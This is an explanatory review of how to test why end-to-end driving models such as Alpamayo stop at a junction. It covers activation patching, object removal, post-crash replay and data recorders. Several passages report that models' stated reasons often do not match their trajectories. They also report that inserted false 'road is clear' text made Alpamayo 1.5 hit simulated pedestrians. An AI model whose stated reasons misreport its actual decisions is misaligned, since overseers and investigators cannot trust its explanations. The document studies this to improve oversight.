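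A test on a robot model shows that information can be present but have little effect. In *STAGE* (2026), the researchers took 100 pairs of instructions that differed in the target object, and copied the internal state for one target into the run for the other. In only 37 percent of cases did the robot's action move towards the action for the target whose state was copied in. The researchers call the check preliminary and warn that it doesn't prove the model ignores the information.

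### Following a removed object through Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1's activations for the original images and the same images with objects removed. They did this in the image encoder, the 36 layers of the language model, and the action expert (their "trajectory expert"), which produces the plan. They measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is zero when two lists of activations point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

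In the language model, the difference stayed flat until about layer 15. At the position of the removed object, it then rose to about 0.06 (roughly 20 degrees) for buses but stayed near zero for cars. At the last token, which the researchers treat as the handoff to the trajectory expert, the difference peaked between layers 20 and 25 and then shrank. The median at the handoff was 0.0002, or about 1 degree.

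The image encoder measurements are harder to accept. The paper reports negative differences of around 10⁻⁷ at the positions of the removed objects and concludes that the edited regions are more self-consistent than the originals. But the difference is calculated as 1 minus a cosine similarity, which can't be negative, and values of this size are typical of rounding errors. If they are rounding errors, the encoder's output did not change where the object had disappeared. That would be strange, since the language model receives the scene through the encoder, and would suggest a fault in the measurement.

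The researchers then divided the removals into four groups. They split them at the median difference at the handoff point, and at the median change in the accuracy of the model's best trajectory:

| | Smaller change in accuracy | Larger change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller difference at the handoff | 33.1% ("transparent") | 16.9% ("silent") |
| Larger difference at the handoff | 16.9% ("decoupled") | 33.0% ("coupled") |

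The "silent" removals are the most interesting because they changed the output but left almost no trace at the handoff point. In one scene, a silent removal moved the plan by an average of 1.18 metres. Panda and colleagues conclude that some influence bypasses the last token.

This is plausible because the trajectory expert also has direct access to the language model's stored results for the image. An engineer who checked only the last token could wrongly conclude that the light had no influence.

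The share of silent removals is less informative than it looks, because splitting two measures at their medians always makes diagonally opposite cells of the table equal, and two unrelated measures would put 25 percent in every cell. Some silent removals may also be noise, because the researchers sorted them by the accuracy of the best sampled trajectory, although they had rejected a best-of-several measure for ranking objects because it can reflect chance.

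They also describe the trajectory expert as an amplifier, because the differences in it were on average 115 to 180 times as large as at the handoff point, the last token. For silent removals, the ratio exceeded 1,000 in some scenes. If the information reaches the expert by another route, the ratio overstates the amplification, because it divides by the tiny difference at the last token.

In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), the researchers hid the tokens of the model's written text from every layer of the trajectory expert and left everything else unchanged. Hiding the traffic signal's image tokens in the same way would test whether the plan depends on information the trajectory expert gets directly from the image.

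### Copying the green light into the red scene

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of the internal state carries the effect of an edit. For the traffic light, an engineer would use the two scenes with an empty crossing:

1. Run the model on the scene with the green light and store the activations at the signal's image tokens in one layer.
2. Run it on the scene with the red light, using the same seed, and replace the activations at those tokens with the stored ones.
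3. Let the model finish its calculation and measure the planned distance.

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

(D_patched − D_red) / (D_green − D_red)

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses this formula for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. In the earlier invented example, the car plans to drive 1 m on red and 20 m on green when the crossing is empty. If the patch changes the plan to 10.5 m, it restores half of the effect. With the pedestrian present, a good model would plan to stop in both scenes, so the denominator would be close to zero and the result would be meaningless.

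Recolouring the light shows whether its colour matters, and patching shows where the model represents the colour and how far that information has spread. If patching the signal's tokens restores the full effect in an early layer but none in a late one, the information has moved to other tokens between those layers. Patching in an early layer also reduces the effect of careless editing, because changes the editor made elsewhere in the image are mostly left out of the patched run.

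*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that patching requires one extra run for every layer and position. Alpamayo 1 has 180 tokens per camera image and 36 language-model layers, so patching every token separately would take 6,480 runs for one camera. Patching only the signal's tokens, all together, takes 36 runs. A distant signal may share its token with sky or a building, which makes the patch less precise.

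The results of patching depend heavily on which tokens are patched. Studies of language models often patch only the last token. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that this didn't work in nine models that also take images, because the visual information is spread over many image tokens. Patching only the text tokens changed the answer in at most 2 percent of cases. In the larger models tested, patching only the image tokens had the same effect as patching all tokens. This fits the silent removals in Alpamayo and is another reason not to rely on the last token.

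A patch also needs a control. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of navigation robots, copied part of the internal state from a mirrored scene and compared the effect with that of 20 random changes of the same size. As another control for the traffic light, an engineer could patch in activations from a scene where the red signal has been cut out and blended back in, still red.

No published study appears to have patched activations between two versions of the same driving scene. Motzkus and Bernhard come closest, but they replaced features with dataset averages, which shows that a feature matters but doesn't link it to a change in the light. Panda and colleagues list activation patching among their tools but report no results from it. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that changed the internal representations of small networks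 without cameras as they chose between "go" and "stop" at a junction on a grid.

The two-by-two test doesn't show whether the pedestrian contributed to a good model's original stop or would have mattered only under a green light. Patching could also help here. An engineer who has found a general stop feature could take the original scene, replace the activations at the pedestrian's position with those from the empty crossing, and measure the stop feature instead of the plan. If the feature falls while the car stays stopped, the pedestrian was contributing. If it stays the same, the pedestrian may have mattered only under a green light, or the red light may already have raised the feature to its maximum.

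## Can the model's own stated reason be trusted?

Vision-language-action models can output a reason in plain English, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian", which is easier to read than attention maps or internal features. How much this reason reveals about the plan depends on how the model learned to write such sentences and on whether editing the reason changes the trajectory.

### How a model learns to give reasons

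Before it plans, Alpamayo writes text, usually one sentence, that NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the training sentences come from 700,000 video segments of recorded driving. In each segment the engineers chose a keyframe, typically half a second before the car began to brake, turn or otherwise change its behaviour. An annotator watched the two seconds before the keyframe and marked anything that might affect the decision, such as a red light. The annotator then watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking it to the marked causes. This order keeps annotators from citing events that hadn't happened yet. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the sentences, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

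Each training sentence is therefore an observer's judgement of why a human driver acted. The model learns to write similar sentences about similar images, and this step doesn't compare its sentences with its own calculations.

The fixed list allows only one decision about speed. As in the *DriveFoundry* labels, stopping for a red light and yielding to a pedestrian are separate decisions, so at our junction the annotator must choose one, although the sentence can mention other causes. Under the guidelines, annotators should also prefer the immediate cause, which for a car queuing at a red light is the stopped vehicle ahead, not the light. Because the keyframes come from moments when the driving changes, few of the sentences are likely to explain why a car remains stopped.

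After this imitation stage, the training method adds reinforcement learning with three rewards. The first is a large language model's grade of the text, from 0 to 5, against the annotated sentence. The second is for the quality of the trajectory. For the third, a program converts the trajectory into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", works out the intended manoeuvre from the text, and gives a 1 if the two agree on both speed and direction, or a 0 otherwise. If the car plans to stay stopped, "stop because the light is red" and "stop for the pedestrian" both earn a 1, so this reward teaches the model to match its stated decision to its plan but doesn't test the reason.

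### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) adds that reasoning is functional if writing it improves the model's driving. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires the scene to influence the plan only through the text. Alpamayo doesn't satisfy this because its plan can also draw on the images directly. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses a weaker definition. The output must be consistent, and inserting contrary reasoning must change the later reasoning or the answer.

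For the stop at the junction, whether the plan depends on the text and whether the text gives the right reason for the plan are separate questions. If the red light causes both the stop and the sentence "because the light is red" by separate routes, the sentence gives the right reason, even though deleting it would not change the plan. A model might also infer a red light from the stopped cars around it, write that the light is red, and then follow its own text. The sentence would then help cause the stop but give the wrong reason for it.

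### Editing the text and keeping the images

Manalu and colleagues tested whether plans depend on the text in four models: Alpamayo 1.5, the earlier Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA and ORION. They let each model write its text, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model plan again from the same images and random seed. There were five kinds of edit:

- *Delete* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
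- *Swap* inserts the decision sentence from another scene.
- *Mistake* has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left".
- *Negate* uses a template to reverse the decision, so a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian becomes one about a clear path.

Any change of wording might move the plan a little, so the researchers also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning. With M as the mean displacement between two plans, the effect of an edit is

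M(edited text, original text) − M(paraphrase, original text)

They then divided this effect by the effect of blanking the cameras, as they did for object removals. In a hypothetical example, an edit moves the plan by 0.8 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 metres. The edit's effect is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 metres, or 20 percent of the camera effect.

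These are the results as percentages of the camera effect. ORION's come from a dataset called DriveLM and the others from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV:

| Edit | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0% | 7% | 26% | 7% |
| Filler | 3% | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Swap | 14% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistake | 19% | 15% | 10% | −1% |
| Negate | 18% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

AutoVLA and ORION react mainly to whether there is any text. For ORION, reversing the decision with *Mistake* had no more effect than a paraphrase. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on DriveLM.

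Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of the text, since all three edits that change the decision move its plan much more than the other edits do. Deleting the text has almost no effect, perhaps because the images already contain the same information. If so, the text matters only when it contradicts the images.

Even these effects are modest. The 18 percent for *Negate* corresponds to a mean displacement of 0.6 metres, about one eighteenth of the distance a car would cover in a normal start from rest. The template also suits a stationary car poorly, because its instruction is to proceed at the current speed, which is zero.

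The edits change the decision, sometimes along with the reason, so they show whether the plan follows words like "stop" or "nudge left" but don't isolate the effect of a reason like "because the light is red".

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests in the CARLA simulator and also recorded the direction of the change. On an empty road with a green light, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 a text about braking for a pedestrian who wasn't there. The distance it planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.35 metres on average, while a text about accelerating raised it by 0.08 metres. When the car carried out its plans, 5.9 seconds of false pedestrian texts left it 14.9 metres behind its normal position. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the act of inserting text did not cause these effects.

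ORION's plan also responded to inserted text, but not to its meaning. One of its own braking texts shortened the plan by 0.437 metres, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

In one test, the researchers put an obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text meaning that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 had always stopped for these obstacles when it wrote its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when the obstacle is less conspicuous. They regard these effect sizes as upper limits because Alpamayo was trained on real footage and probably sees less well in a simulator.

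### Removing the object that the text mentions

Editing the text doesn't show whether the stated reason matches anything in the scene. Manalu and colleagues therefore used the tool human raters had preferred to remove the object each model had given as a reason, then had the model write a new text and plan. They tested three models, with between 104 and 164 such objects for each.

The new texts no longer described the removed objects as present or relevant. This is encouraging because a model that only gave stock reasons might have kept mentioning a pedestrian at every crossing.

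The trajectories didn't always change when the stated reasons did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. In the edited scene, its stated plan was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

At our junction, the text could be right to change while the plan stays the same. If the pedestrian disappears while the light is red, a good model's text should mention the light instead of the pedestrian, and its plan should keep the car where it is. The mismatch in the truck example is a fault because the new text described a different manoeuvre.

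### When the text and the trajectory disagree

Manalu and colleagues also compared the text with the trajectory in unedited scenes. Whenever a model wrote that it would move left or right, they checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Direction agreed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
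| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

Both Alpamayo models did no better than chance. For Alpamayo 1.5, the typical end points of "left" and "right" trajectories were 0.01 metres apart, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

Measurement may explain part of this. A car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right can easily end up to the right of where it was pointing. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, warn that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, and they found that automatic checks improved when they took the lane into account. When people judged 100 sound texts from Alpamayo 1.5, the trajectory matched the text in 74 cases. That study covered all kinds of manoeuvre, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it suggests that 46 percent understates the agreement in general.

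Agreement between a model's text and its plan is also weak evidence that the plan depends on the text. AutoVLA's text usually matches its trajectory, yet changing the meaning of the text has little effect on the plan. In CARLA, ORION's text and actions agreed more often than Alpamayo's, but shuffling the words in ORION's text made no difference to its driving. The text and the plan probably agree because both are based on the same images.

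### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) take the most sceptical position. They hypothesise that current training makes the written reasoning "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan, and that the plan comes mostly from the car's speed and past positions, which these models receive as text. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

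To test this, they built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples and trained versions of the same model with different parts of the data missing. The scores are for three seconds of driving, and higher is better:

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No written reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
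| No motion data or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A model that received no images and wrote no reasons drove as well as the full version. Reinforcement learning didn't connect the model's stated reasons to its plans. In every sample the researchers inspected, mirroring the sideways part of the car's past path reversed the direction of the plan, but the model still gave reasons for the original manoeuvre.

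Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one particular model relies on its text. The objection applies to the table but not to another test in the study, in which Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the full version's text with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores barely changed, at 92.39 and 92.17.

A better objection is that speed and recent positions can predict most driving over a span as short as three seconds. The hypothesis also doesn't fit Alpamayo 1.5, whose plan responds to the meaning of its text. It seems reasonable to treat decoupling as a common result of training and to test for it in each model. Decoupling is most likely to cause confusion when the car is stopped, because the inertia problem can keep the car still whatever reason the text gives.

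### Questions about causes

Another way to test whether a model understands causes is to ask it about them. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes and sorts the objects in each scene into three groups. An active object, such as a green light, affects what the car is doing now. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian waiting beside the crossing, could soon affect it. A distractor, such as a car parked out of the way, is visible but irrelevant.

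The best of 13 models, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on a model of the same family, answered 36.9 percent correctly. Some of that shortfall may come from the format, because the scoring program counted answers it couldn't read as wrong. Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences between driving models and their general-purpose counterparts to the rewards used in training. Accuracy dropped most where the rewards tied reasoning to familiar trajectories, though the researchers could compare only four pairs of models.

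The benchmark also includes 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, which it describes to the models in words. Across the models, accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to error in predicting the car's ordinary trajectory (a correlation of −0.1). Good answers about causes are therefore a poor guide to how well a model plans, and they don't show which causes affect its own plan.

An object is "active" if removing it for the preceding two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. If either the red light or the pedestrian at our junction would have stopped the car on its own, then strictly speaking neither is active. The people who reviewed the labels may well have corrected such cases, but a model that correctly answers "both" could in principle lose points.

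In a single scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with reasons for incompatible manoeuvres, and its trajectory didn't change. The larger studies found that the trajectory does respond to the text on average, so the images or the car's motion may have outweighed the text in this scene.

### The developers' case

The developers of these models have good arguments for stated reasons. One is that they improve driving. On difficult scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a model trained to write reasons had an average error of 0.868 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.994 metres for one trained only on trajectories. Each figure is for the best of six predictions. This shows that training a model to write reasons helps it drive, but it doesn't show that any particular reason it writes is true.

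Training a model to make its text and actions agree also seems to help. In NVIDIA's own evaluation, reinforcement learning raised this agreement by 37 percent. In the text edits, Alpamayo 1.5, which had this kind of training, responded to meaning more consistently than the released Alpamayo-R1, which did not. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the difference may not be due to this training.

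Foutter and colleagues found a weaker connection between text and trajectory when they compared versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The trajectories often improved even where the text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check five links in the reasoning, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the trajectory fits the justification. When they used its verdicts as a reward for another driving model, 61.4 percent of outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 percent when they trained on trajectory error alone. The trajectory error was about 4 percent higher.

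Foutter and colleagues then inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both text and trajectory in 7.6 percent of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6 percent. The difference is about two scenes, which is very little evidence that consistency training makes a model more faithful. They acknowledge that a model can produce perfectly consistent text while computing its plan another way.

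The strongest practical argument for using a stated reason is that it can help flag danger even if it isn't faithful. Yu and colleagues judged a third of 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't in the scene or wasn't clearly visible. Among the 100 reliable texts, 7 of the 26 trajectories that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. A program that compares the text with the trajectory could therefore catch some dangerous trajectories before the car follows them, although false alarms were common.

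### Testing "because the light is red"

Suppose the model writes "stop because the light is red" at our junction. We can check this claim with the two-by-two test from earlier, letting the model write a new text for each scene. If the car stops at a red light when the crossing is empty, and goes when we change only the light to green, its plan depends on the light. The claim is then true of the model in that setting, whether or not the text affected the plan.

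To find out whether the text played a part, the engineer can save the texts from those two runs and exchange them. This gives four combinations of images and text, all with an empty crossing:

| How the light affects the plan | Red image, red text | Red image, green text | Green image, red text | Green image, green text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only through the text | stop | go | stop | go |
| Only directly from the image | stop | stop | go | go |
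| By both routes, each enough to stop the car | stop | stop | stop | go |
| By both routes, both needed to stop the car | stop | go | go | go |
| Not at all | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The claim is true in every row except the last. The text helps to stop the car in the first, third and fourth rows. No published study appears to have run this test with a traffic light, but similar trials paired a real obstacle with a false "road is clear" text. A traffic light takes up far less of the image than a car blocking the lane, so Alpamayo 1.5 might well follow a false text about a green light.

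One more edit would separate the effect of the stated reason from the effect of the decision to stop. With a green light and an empty crossing, the engineer inserts "stop because the light is red", then "stop for the pedestrian", then just "stop". If all three shorten the plan equally, the word "stop" is causing the change and the stated reason has no additional effect.

A model's stated reason can be true but incomplete. A good model stops for the red light and would also have stopped for the pedestrian, so "because the light is red" gives one sufficient cause and omits the other. Training on a single decision about speed makes such omissions likely. If the car drives through the red light when the pedestrian is removed from the scene, the stated reason is false. If the car still stops, the reason is true, but it doesn't show that the pedestrian didn't matter.

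The scene with a green light and the pedestrian still crossing shows whether the omission matters. A good model keeps the car stopped and gives the pedestrian as the reason. If the text still mentions a red light, it no longer matches the scene. If the text mentions the pedestrian but the car sets off, the model has detected the person and described the right response, but planned a different one.

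## Can a stop on a public road be tested after the event?

The tests above assume that an engineer has both the driving model and its inputs. After a stop on a public road, the inputs may be gone, and the manufacturer may be the only one with the model. The two-by-two test is still possible if someone kept enough data to run the model again. It will explain the stop only if the driving model caused it, rather than another part of the car.

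### What an investigator needs

Suppose the car stops at our junction and a van runs into the back of it. To find out why the car stopped, an investigator needs:

- raw images from every camera the model uses, starting a few seconds before the braking, and any laser or radar measurements
- the car's speed, past positions and route over the same period, and the map it was using
- the exact software, including the network's parameters and settings
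- a computer that can run this software on the recorded data
- the plans the model produced on the road, and the commands that reached the brakes

A version number is useful for the test only if the manufacturer has kept that version of the software. Testing a newer version would show how the car would behave now, after further training that may have changed its response to red lights or pedestrians.

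### Why a replay may differ from the drive

Before editing anything, the investigator should replay the original recording and compare the resulting plan with the one the car logged. Even with complete data, the two may differ. The car may not have stored the random numbers the model drew. A different chip may also add long sums in a different order, which changes the rounding. The change in rounding usually makes little difference, but in a VLA it can occasionally change a word of the text the model generates, and then the plan.

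A replay typically processes every camera image in order, but on the road a busy computer may process an image late or skip it. Some models also carry over internal results from earlier images, so a replay has to start early enough to rebuild them.

The replay is probably close enough if the investigator runs the original recording with 30 seeds and the logged plan falls within the range of the replayed plans. But if the car logged a firm stop and drives on in most of the replays, something that held it back is missing from the data, and editing the images can't show what it was.

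### When something else stopped the car

A car in commercial service may have several systems that can stop it. An emergency braking system may respond to radar, a rule-based check may reject any plan that crosses the stop line on red, and a remote worker may send advice. The car may therefore have stopped even though the driving model planned to drive on. Comparing the logged plan with the brake commands would show whether this happened.

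Two systems can also each be enough to stop the car. Suppose the model planned to stop for the pedestrian, but a separate check would have stopped the car for the red light anyway. Editing only the model's images explains the model's plan, but to explain the stop, the investigator has to rerun every system with the same edit. Removing the pedestrian then means removing the pedestrian's laser and radar measurements as well as the pixels.

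### What the car would have done next

Running the model in open loop on an edited frame shows what the plan depended on, but not what the car would have done next, which is often what matters after an accident.

In the earlier invented example, the model planned to drive 14 metres when the light was green and the pedestrian was still crossing. The car would not necessarily have hit anyone, because driving models make a new plan several times a second and the car carries out only the beginning of each one. Accelerating gently at 1.12 m/s², it would move about 0.6 metres in the first second. By then the model would have newer images, in which the pedestrian might look closer or have left the lane, and the car might well brake.

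The opposite error is also possible, because the 2-metre rule counts a plan to creep forward 0.5 metres in five seconds as a stop. A car that kept following such plans would move 3 metres in half a minute, perhaps past the stop line.

One way to test a car in closed loop is to use a real one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires this for cars that park themselves. Testers place an object in the car's path, for example behind a curve or on a ramp, and check that the car stops, then remove the object and check that it continues. This is like removing the pedestrian from the scene, but physically instead of by inpainting. However, testers remove the object only after the car has stopped, so to find out why it stopped, they would also need a run in which the path was clear from the start.

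### Rebuilding or generating the street

An investigator can't restage a busy junction exactly, but a simulator may reproduce it closely. In a three-dimensional reconstruction like those of Hu and colleagues, the driving model can control the simulated car and receive new images as it moves.

These images are most reliable near the car's original route, because the cameras recorded the street only from there. If the recording ends while the car is still waiting, the software has to estimate much of how the far side of the junction looks up close. A recording that continues until the car drives across contains those views.

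A generative world model instead learns from many recordings how traffic develops, then generates a continuation of the scene. Some of these models produce realistic video, while others, including *CounterScene*, predict only how road users move, as seen from above. *CounterScene* predicts each road user's path over a short period, updates the scene and predicts again, so when it changes one road user's behaviour, the others can react.

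*CounterScene* creates collisions by steering one road user towards the point where its path crosses the car's and shrinking the gap between their arrival times. In long simulations, this produced collisions in 22.7 percent of cases, compared with 12.3 percent for the best earlier method, and the movements were more realistic. This is useful for finding hazards, but *CounterScene* produces no camera images, so it can't supply the input for an end-to-end model.

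Any world model also adds its own assumptions to the result. In most recordings, pedestrians cross while the cars have a red light. A world model trained on these recordings may make the pedestrian hurry or turn back when an investigator turns the light green, and the car may then set off because the crossing is empty. The investigator should check what the other road users did in each simulation before attributing the change in the car's behaviour to the light.

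### How CEMA samples alternative futures

CEMA, the rollback program by Gyevnar and colleagues mentioned earlier, turns closed-loop simulation into an explanation in words. They tested it on IGP2, a planner made of separate modules that chooses among manoeuvres such as continuing, changing lanes and stopping. A question such as "Why did you change lanes?" goes through four steps:

1. CEMA rolls the scene back. To find causes in the behaviour of other vehicles, it returns to the start of the action before the lane change. To find the planner's aims, it returns only to just before the lane change.
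2. It simulates 100 futures from that point. In each one, it draws a destination and path for every other vehicle from IGP2's own predictions, and IGP2 plans the car's response. A small adjustment ensures that even unlikely behaviour sometimes occurs.
3. It ranks the possible causes. Each future becomes a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether vehicle 1 slowed down, stopped or was faster than the car. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then predicts from these features whether the car changed lanes. The features with the largest weights rank highest.
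4. A rule-based language program puts the top causes into a sentence.

CEMA runs the regression separately for the periods before and after the lane change would begin, because the same behaviour can have opposite effects at different times. To explain the lane change in terms of the planner's aims, it compares the average rewards in futures with and without the lane change. If the largest difference is in travel time, it outputs "It will decrease the time to goal." If the user then asks why, the explanation is that vehicle 1 will be slower.

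Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenes, none of which resembles our junction. Its top causes agreed with expert explanations from the paper that introduced IGP2, even when the researchers extended one scene to 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The ranking was also fairly stable with far fewer than 100 futures, and when the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour were less accurate. The agreement is good evidence because IGP2's workings can be inspected, but four scenes are a small sample.

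They also asked 200 people to rate explanations for animated versions of the scenes. CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as the best ones other participants wrote, and people reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars after reading explanations. Neither result is evidence that the explanations were correct, because the raters couldn't know what the planner had computed.

### Using sampled futures at the junction

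CEMA's features describe vehicles, so an engineer would have to add the signal's colour and the pedestrian. The harder problem is that realistic futures preserve the usual link between the two. Suppose a planner responds only to the light, and 100 sampled futures turn out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Futures | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, pedestrian | 40 | 40 |
| Red light, no pedestrian | 10 | 10 |
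| Green light, pedestrian | 2 | 0 |
| Green light, no pedestrian | 48 | 0 |

This planner ignores pedestrians, but the car stops in 40 of the 42 futures with a pedestrian (95 percent) and in 10 of the 58 without one (17 percent), which makes the pedestrian seem to matter a great deal. A regression on both the light and the pedestrian can correct this mistake, but only because the two don't occur in their usual combination in 12 of the futures. If the simulator follows the junction's signal timing strictly, there may be no such futures.

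The remedy is to set the light and the pedestrian independently, so that all four combinations are equally common. This amounts to a two-by-two test with many repetitions.

Even then, the ranking cannot distinguish a planner that stops for either cause from one that stops only when both are present. The regression would give the light and the pedestrian the same weights for both planners, and only its constant term would differ. As with the Shapley shares, the engineer should report how often the car stopped in each of the four combinations.

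Applying CEMA to an end-to-end model would be much harder. Each future would need camera images for every moment, and the network has no separate rewards from which to infer its aims.

### What the car has to record

Testing a stop afterward depends on what data the car has stored. Ordinary crash recorders are of little use. They typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian may leave no record (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*).

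Regulators are therefore introducing a separate recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022), the international working group responsible for the recorder defined its main purpose as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated driving system (ADS) was in control. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists two types of data: the times of events such as switching the system on or off, and continuous measurements around triggers such as collisions. Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the recorder, write that these measurements help to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", but neither question covers why the system responded as it did.

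UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had approved rules requiring such a recorder. The rules are not yet in force. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the new Regulation 185, and it fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

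A late change to the draft would help investigators considerably. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group agreed to make camera images mandatory, from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Seven seconds beforehand may still be too short. A car braking from 8 m/s at 2 m/s² needs four seconds to stop. If the van hits the car more than three seconds after the car stops, the images begin after braking has started. If nothing hits the car, a routine stop at a red light probably won't trigger the recorder.

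A binding European Union rule requires fully automated vehicles to record 17 types of occurrence, including detected collisions, system failures, emergency operation, and messages to and from remote operators. For each one, the car must store the time, the position, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The rule doesn't define what counts as a reason or require anyone to test it, so a manufacturer could presumably comply by storing a fault code.

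The list of 17 occurrences does not include an ordinary stop. The only routine manoeuvres on it are lane changes and lane crossings, and the car has to keep most of those entries only if a more serious occurrence follows within 30 seconds. The recommended storage capacity is 2,500 timestamps for six months, or about 14 a day. Such a log could show that a remote operator intervened, but it would not contain the images needed for a replay.

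Great Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and in May 2025 the government was still finalising the detailed rules. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA asked for comments on a related global regulation in January 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country must put such a regulation through its own process and can decline to adopt it. American manufacturers can follow a voluntary standard, SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), which specifies a minimum set of data and a common format. The standard notes that without a human driver, the automated system may be the only witness to a collision.

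### The school bus in Austin

An ongoing investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how much a log can explain without a replay. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, published in March 2026 as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, the car was driving without occupants in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January. The bus was on the other side of the road, picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait.

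The car stopped, and three other vehicles passed the bus. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and no crash occurred.

The video shows how the vehicles moved. The question and answer presumably come from Waymo's records, and they identify a likely cause outside the driving software. An investigator with only the camera images might have concluded that the model had failed to detect the stop arms.

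The findings don't establish whether the answer caused the car to drive on, or what made it stop. The car might have set off even without the answer, for example because other vehicles were passing the bus. The question suggests that the system had detected a possible school bus, but like a VLA's stated reason, it doesn't prove that the bus caused the stop. When the NTSB published its findings, it had not determined the probable cause, and it described no re-simulation.

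The incident was one of many. NHTSA had opened its own investigation in October 2025, after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a school bus in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. School officials in Austin have counted at least 19 violations, and according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, the incidents continued after the update. The update may have been incomplete, or some later incidents may have had a cause it didn't address, such as a wrong answer from a remote worker.

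If Waymo has kept the sensor data and the software, investigators could test the worker's role by replaying the scene with the answer changed to "Yes", and again with no answer. If the car waits in both replays and drives on only after "No", its departure depended on that answer. Investigators could then remove the passing vehicles to see whether they mattered too. A replay of the car's software can't explain why the worker answered "No". For that, investigators would need to know which images the worker received, how clear they were, and how long the worker had to decide.
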